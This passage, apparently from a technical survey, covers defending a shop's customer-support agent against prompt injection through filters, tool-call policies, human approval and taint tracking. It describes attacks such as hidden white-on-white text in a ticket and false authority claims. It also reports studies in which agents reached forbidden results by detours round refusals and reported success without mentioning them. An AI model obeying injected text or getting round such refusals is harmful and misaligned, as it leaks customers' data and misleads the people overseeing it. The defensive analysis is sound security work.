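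On selected test cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively broke every case with only limited feedback. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues similarly bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the shop would lack. A sidecar doesn't need to reveal its confidence score, and the shop might notice thousands of experimental tickets. Hiding the score is worthwhile but gives limited protection, because an attacker can download any public filter and practise on a private copy. The percentages also can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests varied. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, not to protect agents from hostile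 documents.

The age of the models is a better reason for caution. To succeed, an injection had to pass the filter and then make the model behind it follow the injected instructions. Some of those models were weak by current standards, and a filter in front of a more resistant model would be harder to attack. The study still shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of how well a filter works against an attacker who adapts.

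### Two systems called Cognitive Firewall

Two unrelated research systems are called Cognitive Firewall. The one by Guida and colleagues uses a judge model to make four separate checks on a conversation. It let through 2% and 14% of the attacks in the two sets of multi-turn attacks. It also cut attack success from 45% to 1% on 100 direct requests for harmful content, and from 10% to zero on 50 conversations that escalated gradually.

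The firewall refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Commercial and open guard models either let through more attacks or refused more harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 refused only 3% of the harmless prompts but let through 36% and 38% of the two multi-turn sets. Granite Guardian let through 20% and 26% but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. On the attacks written by people, the firewall's lead over Granite Guardian was small enough that it could be due to chance.

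The authors also wrote 20 attacks aimed at weak points in their own design, and the firewall stopped 18. This test was much milder than the one Nasr and colleagues used, because nobody refined the attacks after they failed.

The shop could not use this firewall on its tickets without changes. It protects a chatbot from its own user, and its checks look for requests for things like weapons, malware or harassment, not requests to email a customer list. The check for false authority blocked 12 of 16 users' attempts to claim powers they didn't have, but it is designed to ignore statements about other people, so it would probably pass a ticket that describes somebody else's address as a verified finance contact.

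The other system, described in *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026), is closer to the shop's problem. It uses three layers to protect an agent that works in a web browser and reads pages written by strangers. First, a check in the browser looks for hidden text. Then a judge model on a server, Llama 3 8B in the prototype, looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. Last, a fixed rule in the browser blocks any request that goes to a site not on an approved list, or that changes something when the user only asked for information.

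The researchers generated 1,000 samples, of which about a third were harmless tasks and 677 were attacks. Adding the layers one at a time gave these results:

| Layers in use | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Hidden-text check | 86.9% |
| Hidden-text check and judge model | 39.2% |
| All three, including the rule on actions | 0.88% (6 attacks) |

With all three layers, the strictest setting, the system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks. The starting figure is 100% because Lan and Kaul counted attacks that passed the checks, whether or not a real agent would have obeyed them. The six attacks that got through used sequences of steps that the rule permitted individually.

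The text layers did less than described. The hidden-text check stopped only 89 of the 240 hidden-text attacks in the samples. It tests for transparent, tiny or off-screen text, but some samples hid text behind other parts of the page. The prototype also doesn't compare the colour of text with its background, so it would have missed the white-on-white order in ticket 4012.

Lan and Kaul then tested three strategies for an attacker who knows the design, with 100 attacks for each. When the attacker split the hostile text across many small pieces of the page, the judge model stopped 93%. When the attacker used polite, businesslike language, the judge stopped only 39%, the rule on actions blocked another 59%, and 2% succeeded. Those two attacks worked because the system uses a model to classify whether the user's task requires changes or only reading, and the hostile text caused it to choose the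 more permissive setting. The third strategy, leaking data through approved sites, never succeeded.

### Models' own resistance

A sidecar's filter protects a model that already resists many injections, so the shop needs to know how often the model fails on its own. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, often give this rate. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports an outside test of 19 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. With one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero with a hundred attempts.

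Anthropic reported in its June card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, resistance to indirect injection improved again in September. The same commentary identifies Mythos 5.1's readiness to accept authorisation claims it can't verify as a relative weakness in its general behaviour. The shop would want to test for this separately, since the reworded ticket relies on such a claim. Anthropic has since released another version, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

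Not long ago the figures were far worse, as Claude Opus 4.5's 4.7% at one attempt and 63.0% at a hundred show. The second number matters more to the shop. Anyone can send it a hundred tickets at almost no cost, and only one has to work. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

For *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, particularly at a hundred attempts, presumably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and never in others.

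Two models with the same single-attempt failure rate can differ widely over repeated attempts. One model might always fail in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, while another has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario. Both have a single-attempt failure rate of 5%. After a hundred attempts per scenario, the first model will still have failed in only 5% of scenarios, but the second will have failed at least once in more than 99%.

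The meaning of a published attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June card, gives an adaptive-attack success rate in coding tasks of 0.41% for the new model and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for each attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the model resisted every attempt in more than 99% of scenarios.

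The best current models are much harder to attack with prompt injection, so a company that uses one needs a filter less than it would have a year ago. But many companies run cheaper models for routine work like answering tickets, and the April results show that models from the same company can differ widely in how well they resist injection. The tests also can't cover every future attack.

### False alarms over a whole task

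Filters make mistakes on harmless text too, and these add up because the sidecar checks every piece of text that the agent reads. Working through ten tickets might take 30 checks, if each ticket involves the customer's message, an order record and a passage from the returns policy. Assume that the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

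1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The filter would interrupt harmless work on about one morning in four. To reduce this to one morning in twenty, it could make at most about one mistake in 585 checks.

Real mistakes are correlated. If a sentence in the returns policy sets off the filter once, it will do so every time, and the shop can fix the problem by approving that document. Correlated mistakes interrupt fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but they repeatedly affect the same people. For example, a customer who reports a suspicious email and quotes it in full may never get a reply.

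Published false-alarm rates need to be read as carefully as attack rates. Guida and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 8% per check on prompts chosen to look harmful. That rate would interrupt 92% of tasks with 30 checks, but ordinary tickets should set off far fewer alarms. Lan and Kaul's 1.7% is the rate for a whole task, so the shop shouldn't multiply it by the number of checks.

Raising the score at which the filter acts reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Sending every flagged ticket to an employee avoids losing genuine complaints. But if nearly all the flagged tickets are harmless, the employee will probably start approving them without reading them closely.

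### Filters as one layer

Filter developers can argue that no single control has to be perfect. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors limited but useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Narisetty and colleagues also see value in filters as one layer, but deny that they can guarantee anything.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Many attackers do not adapt. Somebody who plants the same hidden text on hundreds of websites for any agent to read isn't studying the shop's sidecar, and a simple filter will stop much of that traffic. A filter also makes repeated attempts visible, so a shop can block a sender after the second flagged ticket from the same address. Benchmarks that allow a hundred attempts leave out this kind of response.

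Multiplying the error rates of the filter and the model gives the overall rate of successful attacks only if the two fail independently. If they do, a filter that misses 10% of attacks and a model that obeys 1% would together let one attack in a thousand succeed. But an attacker will look for texts on which both fail. Polite business language is a likely candidate, since it resembles the harmless text that both are supposed to accept.

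In Lan and Kaul's tests, the rule on actions stopped nearly everything that the text layers let through, including most of the politely worded attacks. A team that can deploy only one control should therefore limit what the agent may do. If it can add a second, that should be a filter set to raise few false alarms.

Limits on an agent's actions can't fully replace text screening. A ticket could contain a false returns policy that leads the agent to tell a customer that the shop doesn't refund kettles. The agent would be using a permitted tool to write to a permitted recipient, so only the text would be left to check.

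## Authorising tool calls

The agent can issue a refund or send an email only by calling a tool, and a call's tool name and labelled arguments are much easier to check than the text of a ticket. The check must determine which tools the model can see, which it may call, with what arguments and how often, and which calls need a person's approval.

### A policy for refunds and emails

In an informal notation, the shop's rules might look like this:

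```
allow read_ticket, search_documents

allow issue_refund when
    order == ticket.order
    and amount <= order.price
    and refunds_paid(order) == 0
    and (amount <= 50 or manager_approved(order, amount))

allow send_email when
    to == ticket.customer_email
    and attachments == 0
    and emails_sent(ticket) < 2

refuse everything else
```

The sidecar reads the ticket and order details from the shop's database and keeps its own count of refunds and emails. Suppose ticket 4012 concerns order 7731, a kettle that cost £30, and the agent asks to refund £30 on that order. The order matches the ticket, the refund doesn't exceed the price, the shop hasn't already refunded the order, and £30 is below the level that needs a manager's approval, so the sidecar passes the call to the payment service.

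The agent then follows the hidden text and asks to email the customer list to the outside address. Under the earlier Rego rule, the sidecar refuses because the recipient isn't the customer who opened the ticket. It would also have refused because of the attachment alone. If the agent had pasted the list into the body of the email, only the recipient rule would have stopped it.

These rules work only if the sidecar knows which ticket the agent is handling. If the agent supplies the ticket number, a hijacked agent could name another ticket that the attacker had opened from the outside address, and the recipient would then match the address on that ticket. The program that assigns the tickets should supply the number instead.

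A sidecar that limits how often a tool may run should record each call before forwarding it. Otherwise, if two refund requests arrive at the same moment, both checks may find no earlier refund and let the requests through. An error message doesn't prove that a refund failed, because the payment service may have paid and then lost the connection. Mondl and colleagues address this in their policy for a medical agent, which forbids the agent to repeat a write, such as a medication request, if the repeat could create a duplicate record.

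In a simulated airline conversation from *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. This is strict, but a retry may differ from what the customer approved. Automatically written rules can also contradict themselves. One draft rule in *NOMOS* required the agent to identify the customer before using certain tools, including the two that look customers up. The system found the contradiction and exempted those two tools before enforcing the rule.

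### Hiding tools from the model

A simpler control is to leave a tool out of the list the model receives. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with telling the model which tools it may use. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool was tagged with its domain, such as payments or analytics, and each agent's role entitled it to tools with certain tags.

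Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. A quarter named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter began with a harmless request. For each task, the model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from. Uppala compared three conditions: no guidance, a prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, and a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the model's tool list.

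| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Proxy hides forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. In the first column, the models had no instructions about permissions, so picking the tool that best fitted the request was reasonable. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes these figures as failures to obey explicit instructions. The condition with a written allowlist does test prompting, and the allowlist's effect varied widely. For tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool 58% of the time with the allowlist and 52% without it.

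Claims of authority worked best on Haiku. In one task, the user told an analytics agent, "I'm the CFO," and asked it to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Haiku chose Stripe's refund tool. Across all tasks of this type, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the allowlist.

The main experiment forced the models to choose a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala removed this restriction and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the written allowlist, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The forced choice therefore probably inflated Haiku's 11.5%. All three models are also much less capable than today's best models.

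The result of zero follows from the proxy's design. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools that match. The model could still try to call an unlisted tool by inventing its name or copying it from hostile text, so the proxy checks the role again when the call arrives. The result would be the same for any model and any wording of the attack, so the 200 tasks show only that the proxy's code works.

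The guarantee doesn't hold if an attacker steals the key that signs the tokens or plants a hostile tool in the registry. It also doesn't cover an agent that passes its work to another agent with wider permissions. The larger limitation for the shop is that the proxy can only hide or show whole tools, so it would still let the support agent email the customer list to the outside address. Hiding is useful for tools that the agent never needs, such as one that changes the shop's bank details.

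Uppala also ran 140 ordinary requests that the permitted tools could satisfy. Hiding the other tools raised Llama's success rate from 73.6% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%, while Haiku's barely changed, at 16.4% and 18.6%. The proxy refused no legitimate call, so the differences came from how each model chose from a shorter list. On 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, Llama called no tool in 13% of cases when it could see every tool and in 29% when the others were hidden. In the remaining 71% it still made a pointless call, which can cause harm if the tool sends or changes something.

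### Progent's rules for each call

The refund and email policy is similar in form to the tool-call rules in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. Each rule also has a fallback for refused calls, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message.

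A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent works, the model can propose changes based on the results. For example, once the agent has looked up its user's name on Slack, the model can narrow a rule so that messages may go only to that name. A solver, which is a conventional program that settles logical questions, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

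*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent requires approval for any rule change that would allow a new tool call. If hostile text causes the model to propose a rule that lets the agent email a stranger, the solver detects the extra permission.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these tests Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's verdicts had no effect on the 1.0%, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. With the initial rules alone, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

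AgentDojo's attacks are older than Progent, and fixed attacks had also made the filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written to defeat it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. Their attack described the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the policy model would add it to the rules. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the attack success rates:

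| AgentDojo application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, from about 0.5% to 4.2%, for adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

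This test is weak evidence. It used one handwritten attack and eight user tasks per application, and in one application no attack worked even without a defence. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so they show that the result is stable but not that it would hold against other attacks. Narisetty and colleagues did not try any of the stronger methods that Nasr and colleagues had used against the filters, or an attack that relied only on calls the policy already allowed. Their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

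In this setting, the protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The small model may have written poor policies, since Progent used GPT-4o and reported little loss.

### Fixed policies and policies for each task

A fixed policy has to allow every call that any of the agent's tasks might need. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a general assistant that needs its payment tool to refund someone but not to summarise the user's inbox. Allowing payments leaves the user open to theft during the summary, but forbidding them makes refunds impossible. A fixed policy suits the shop's agent much better because that agent does one narrow job.

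Sapien, a system developed mainly at Google, has a model write a new policy for each task before the agent starts. The policy can set the order and number of calls as well as their arguments. For a single refund ticket in the shop, it might be:

```
read_ticket . search_documents* . issue_refund . send_email
```

The dot means "then" and the asterisk means "any number of times". The agent must read the ticket first and can make only one refund and send only one email. Conditions on the arguments can refer to earlier results, for example to require that the refund is for the order in that ticket. If code can't express a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can use a model's yes-or-no answer. An attacker who manipulates that model into outputting yes still has to satisfy all the other conditions.

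Tiffany and colleagues tested security more strictly than most. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, was harder because the attacks mostly needed the same tools as the user's task. On the full set of 212 attacks, tested with one model, Sapien ruled out 65% and the plain list 32%. On a smaller set, Sapien ruled out between 62.5% and 85% across four models.

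Progent's 1.0% isn't comparable with these results, because every attack that the agent ignored also lowers it. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien didn't rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as the content of a message to a permitted recipient.

Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Some policies failed because the model had to guess what the data would look like. One required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", which the database listed as "London Luxury".

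An attacker who controls text that the policy model reads could influence the policy. Sapien's policy model normally reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no web pages, emails or tool results. An attacker who runs an MCP server could still influence it through a tool's description. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this risk by assuming that tools behave as documented. Progent's policy model is more exposed because it reads tool results when it updates the rules.

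Sapien makes an exception when the user delegates part of the task to another text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. It leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the list then expresses the user's own wishes. That is reasonable for a private list, but anybody can write to the shop's ticket queue. If Sapien treated "work through this morning's tickets" as delegation, the author of ticket 4012 could influence the agent's permissions.

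A company can use fixed rules as an outer limit and let a model write narrower rules for each task. Progent supports this by checking the fixed rules first. But if a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, Progent skips the task's rules, so the company should write the outer limit as prohibitions, such as a ban on any refund above the price of the order.

### What an agent does after a refusal

An agent receives a refusal as text, like any other tool result, and then plans its next step. It may stop, repeat the call or look for another route. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a closely related situation, in which a safety step failed because of a fault. The agents had to back up a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or check access before querying a database. The researchers made the backup, scanning or access service fail and recorded whether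 the agent went ahead without it.

The experiment covered seven models and twelve tasks. When faults targeted the safety step, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs (16%), compared with 9 of 247 (4%) when faults were random. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so checking only the finished work would not have revealed the missing protection. Faults explain only part of the problem, because agents also acted without the required protection in a third of fault-free runs.

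Ma and colleagues then added a gate outside the agent to refuse any operation whose protection was missing. In 864 further runs, they recorded 97 unprotected operations without the gate and none with it. But the refusals also stopped legitimate work. During service failures, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the gate gave a generic refusal. When the refusal specified what was missing and how to obtain it, the model finished 21 of 33.

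Explaining a refusal can also do harm. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested what nine models did after a policy refused a call, with no attacker involved. In 3% to 30% of runs, the agent achieved the forbidden result by a route the policy didn't cover. When the refusal included a well-meant suggestion for how to continue, the rate rose to between 46% and 100% for seven of the models. Agents that got round a refusal sometimes reported success without mentioning it, so the shop should rely on the sidecar's log rather than the agent's summary.

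Removing the suggestions from refusals reduced these detours from 63% to 18% in high-risk cases, averaged over four models. When the software also recorded each forbidden result and blocked every route to it, the rate fell to zero. Agents recovered from ordinary faults almost as often as before. As with Uppala's proxy, the zero rate follows from the design and depends on the software recognising the forbidden result however the agent tries to reach it. A rule in the prompt left the rate at 39%.

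Progent's default refusal message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments, the kind of suggestion that Lian and colleagues warn against. Progent refuses anything that its rules don't allow, so it would refuse most alternatives too, but the message encourages the agent to look for gaps in the rules. A safer message states what the original call lacks, such as a manager's approval for a refund above £50. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), feedback about the missing requirement raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1% and reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719.

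The sidecar also needs to limit how many times an agent can keep trying after its calls are refused. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews each action. If it refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to approve the actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Permitted calls for the wrong purpose

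Argument rules fail when the tool, the recipient and the format are all acceptable but the purpose isn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The call looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the report contains the full invoices and that the user allowed only the totals to be sent.

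The shop's email rules have the same gap, because they don't check what a reply to a customer contains. The limit of two emails per ticket would reduce the damage only slightly, since one email can hold a long list. Somebody who lies about a broken kettle can also get a £30 refund without breaking any rule, though a human clerk might approve it too.

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES, which track where data came from, can catch some of these cases automatically. Many companies rely on a person instead. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans agent-written code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses until somebody approves them. Some agent frameworks also let the reviewer change a call's arguments before approving it, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes. The sidecar should check the edited call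 again, since the reviewer can make mistakes too.

An approval should apply only to the exact call that the person reviewed, and only while the authority behind it remains valid. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 cases in which that authority changed or became impossible to confirm before the agent acted. A gate that relied on the earlier authorisation allowed every action, while one that checked again just before the action blocked them all.

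### How often people catch harmful calls

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, and used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
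| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display stated that the attachment came from the full invoices and that approval would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The explanation's advantage over the log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the explanation reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either display, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps.

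These reviewers knew their task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were harmful. In the shop, harmful requests would be rare and an employee would be trying to finish other work. Anthropic tested a closer case with 1,053 paid testers, who were working on coding tasks when one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

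Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the classifier the default, and the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. But they had an easier job than the reviewer of the auditor's report, because the danger was visible in the command. The decline over a session fits what happens outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, an action went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information.

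People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they are evidently reading them. The shop should therefore ask a manager only about unusual refunds, and show the order, the price and any earlier refunds on the same screen.

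The monitor that supplied Hossain and colleagues' explanations can also block a call without human approval. It records which earlier files and messages went into each new file, and compares that history with the user's instructions. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 harmful requests. When used as a gate, it reduced the rate at which one agent carried out harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%.

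## Tracking untrusted data to the point of action

If the attacker opened ticket 4012 from their own address, the shop's rules would let the agent email them the customer list. Reading the ticket, finding the list and replying to the customer are each allowed, and the harm comes from combining them. To refuse the email, the sidecar has to detect that it contains other customers' data, or that the agent is sending it because a stranger requested it in a ticket.

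### Three properties that are dangerous together

A single tool can combine untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone may file on a public project, read the user's private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes). An attacker could file an issue that told the agent to copy private data into a pull request.

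Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the three properties in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's version of the third property also covers any change the agent can make, so a refund counts even though no data leaves the shop. To comply, the shop could let the agent read tickets only from trusted senders, but that would defeat the purpose of a public help desk. It could cut the agent off from customer records and payments, but then the agent could answer only general questions. More practically, the agent could read everything and draft replies and refunds for an employee to send.

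Meta also lets an agent move from one pair of properties to another partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because any hostile text the agent has read stays in its context.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply when designing an agent, but it covers only what the agent could do. Taint tracking tracks what the agent has actually read, by marking data from untrusted sources and carrying the mark to everything derived from that data.

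### One trust level for the whole context

The simplest kind of taint tracking gives the whole context a single mark. It follows a rule that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977 to protect data from improper changes, and that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level. A program that reads lower-level data drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. For an agent, let *I*(*x*) be the level of a text *x*, and let *r*(*a*) be the level that an action *a* requires. Then

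*I*(context) = min *I*(*x*), taken over every *x* in the context

and the sidecar allows *a* only if

*I*(context) ≥ *r*(*a*)

Suppose the shop uses two levels, 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and requires level 1 for refunds and emails.

| What the agent reads | Its level | Level of the context | Refunds and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| The returns policy | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
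| Ticket 4011, an honest complaint | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| Ticket 4012, with the attacker's request | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| The price of order 7731, from the shop's database | 1 | 0 | Refused |

The rule stops the email with the customer list no matter how the attacker words the ticket, since it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. But it also stops the refund for the kettle and every reply for the rest of the session. Starting a new session for each ticket doesn't help, because the agent has to read a ticket before answering it.

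Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured this loss in task completion on AgentDojo with no attacks present. An ordinary agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks with no policy, and 20.0% under a policy with one label covering its whole context. Developers can recover some of the lost tasks by labeling individual values, keeping untrusted text away from the planning model, or asking a person to vouch for a text.

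### FIDES and labels on single values

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines labels on single values with a planner that doesn't normally read untrusted text. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading what is in it. It can also put a question to a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. In the shop, ticket 4012 might go through these steps:

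1. The planner fetches the ticket. It receives the name `#ticket_text` in place of the customer's words, and the order number and email address as trusted values from the shop's database.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether `#ticket_text` reports a faulty product, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It reads the answer, "yes", and refunds order 7731.
4. It asks the quarantined model to write a reply, which FIDES stores as `#reply`.
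5. It emails `#reply` to the address from the database.

The attacker's request reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search for the customer list. The policy can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted body, because each has its own label. It can also make an exception for yes-or-no answers, since an attacker can hardly fit instructions into one bit. But if that answer decides whether a customer gets a refund, a dishonest customer needs to control only the answer.

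FIDES also labels data by who may read it. A text derived from two sources may go only to people who may read both:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The attacker and the shop's staff may read the ticket, but only staff may read the customer list. So only staff may read a reply that draws on both, and a policy can block it from being sent to the attacker, even though the attacker is the customer on the ticket.

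The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed with no attacks present.

| Application | No policy | One label for the context | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse in travel because the policy already allowed most of the tools there and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks failed by design because they told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

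AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real breach. With the policies off, 21 real attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, whereas a shop doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

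### CaMeL and planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading untrusted data more strictly. One model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls for them. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which the interpreter checks before each tool call.

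FIDES lets its planner open a variable, but doing so lowers the trust level of the context. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to open-ended work, in which the agent learns what to do as it goes.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) later found a much larger gap in task completion when they ran CaMeL with its policies on and nobody available to approve blocked calls. Attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but CaMeL completed 38.0% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 82.7% for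 the undefended agent. The original figures came from o3 and the later ones from GPT-4.1, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that policies blocked every attack but task completion collapsed. With the policies off, CaMeL's separation could fail when a user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, so the attacker's text controlled the agent again.

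Separating the planner from the reader seems to protect better than training a model to tell instructions from data. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compared the two approaches on an agent that used Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks that reframed the request for a secret succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a training method, but never against a simplified version of CaMeL, which separates the planner from the reader.

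### Endorsing a text

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. A person can endorse the text, which means declaring it trusted, and the agent may then act on it. Kolluri and colleagues added this option to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a sensitive tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Prudentia's planner also receives the policies and can look for a plan that obeys them.

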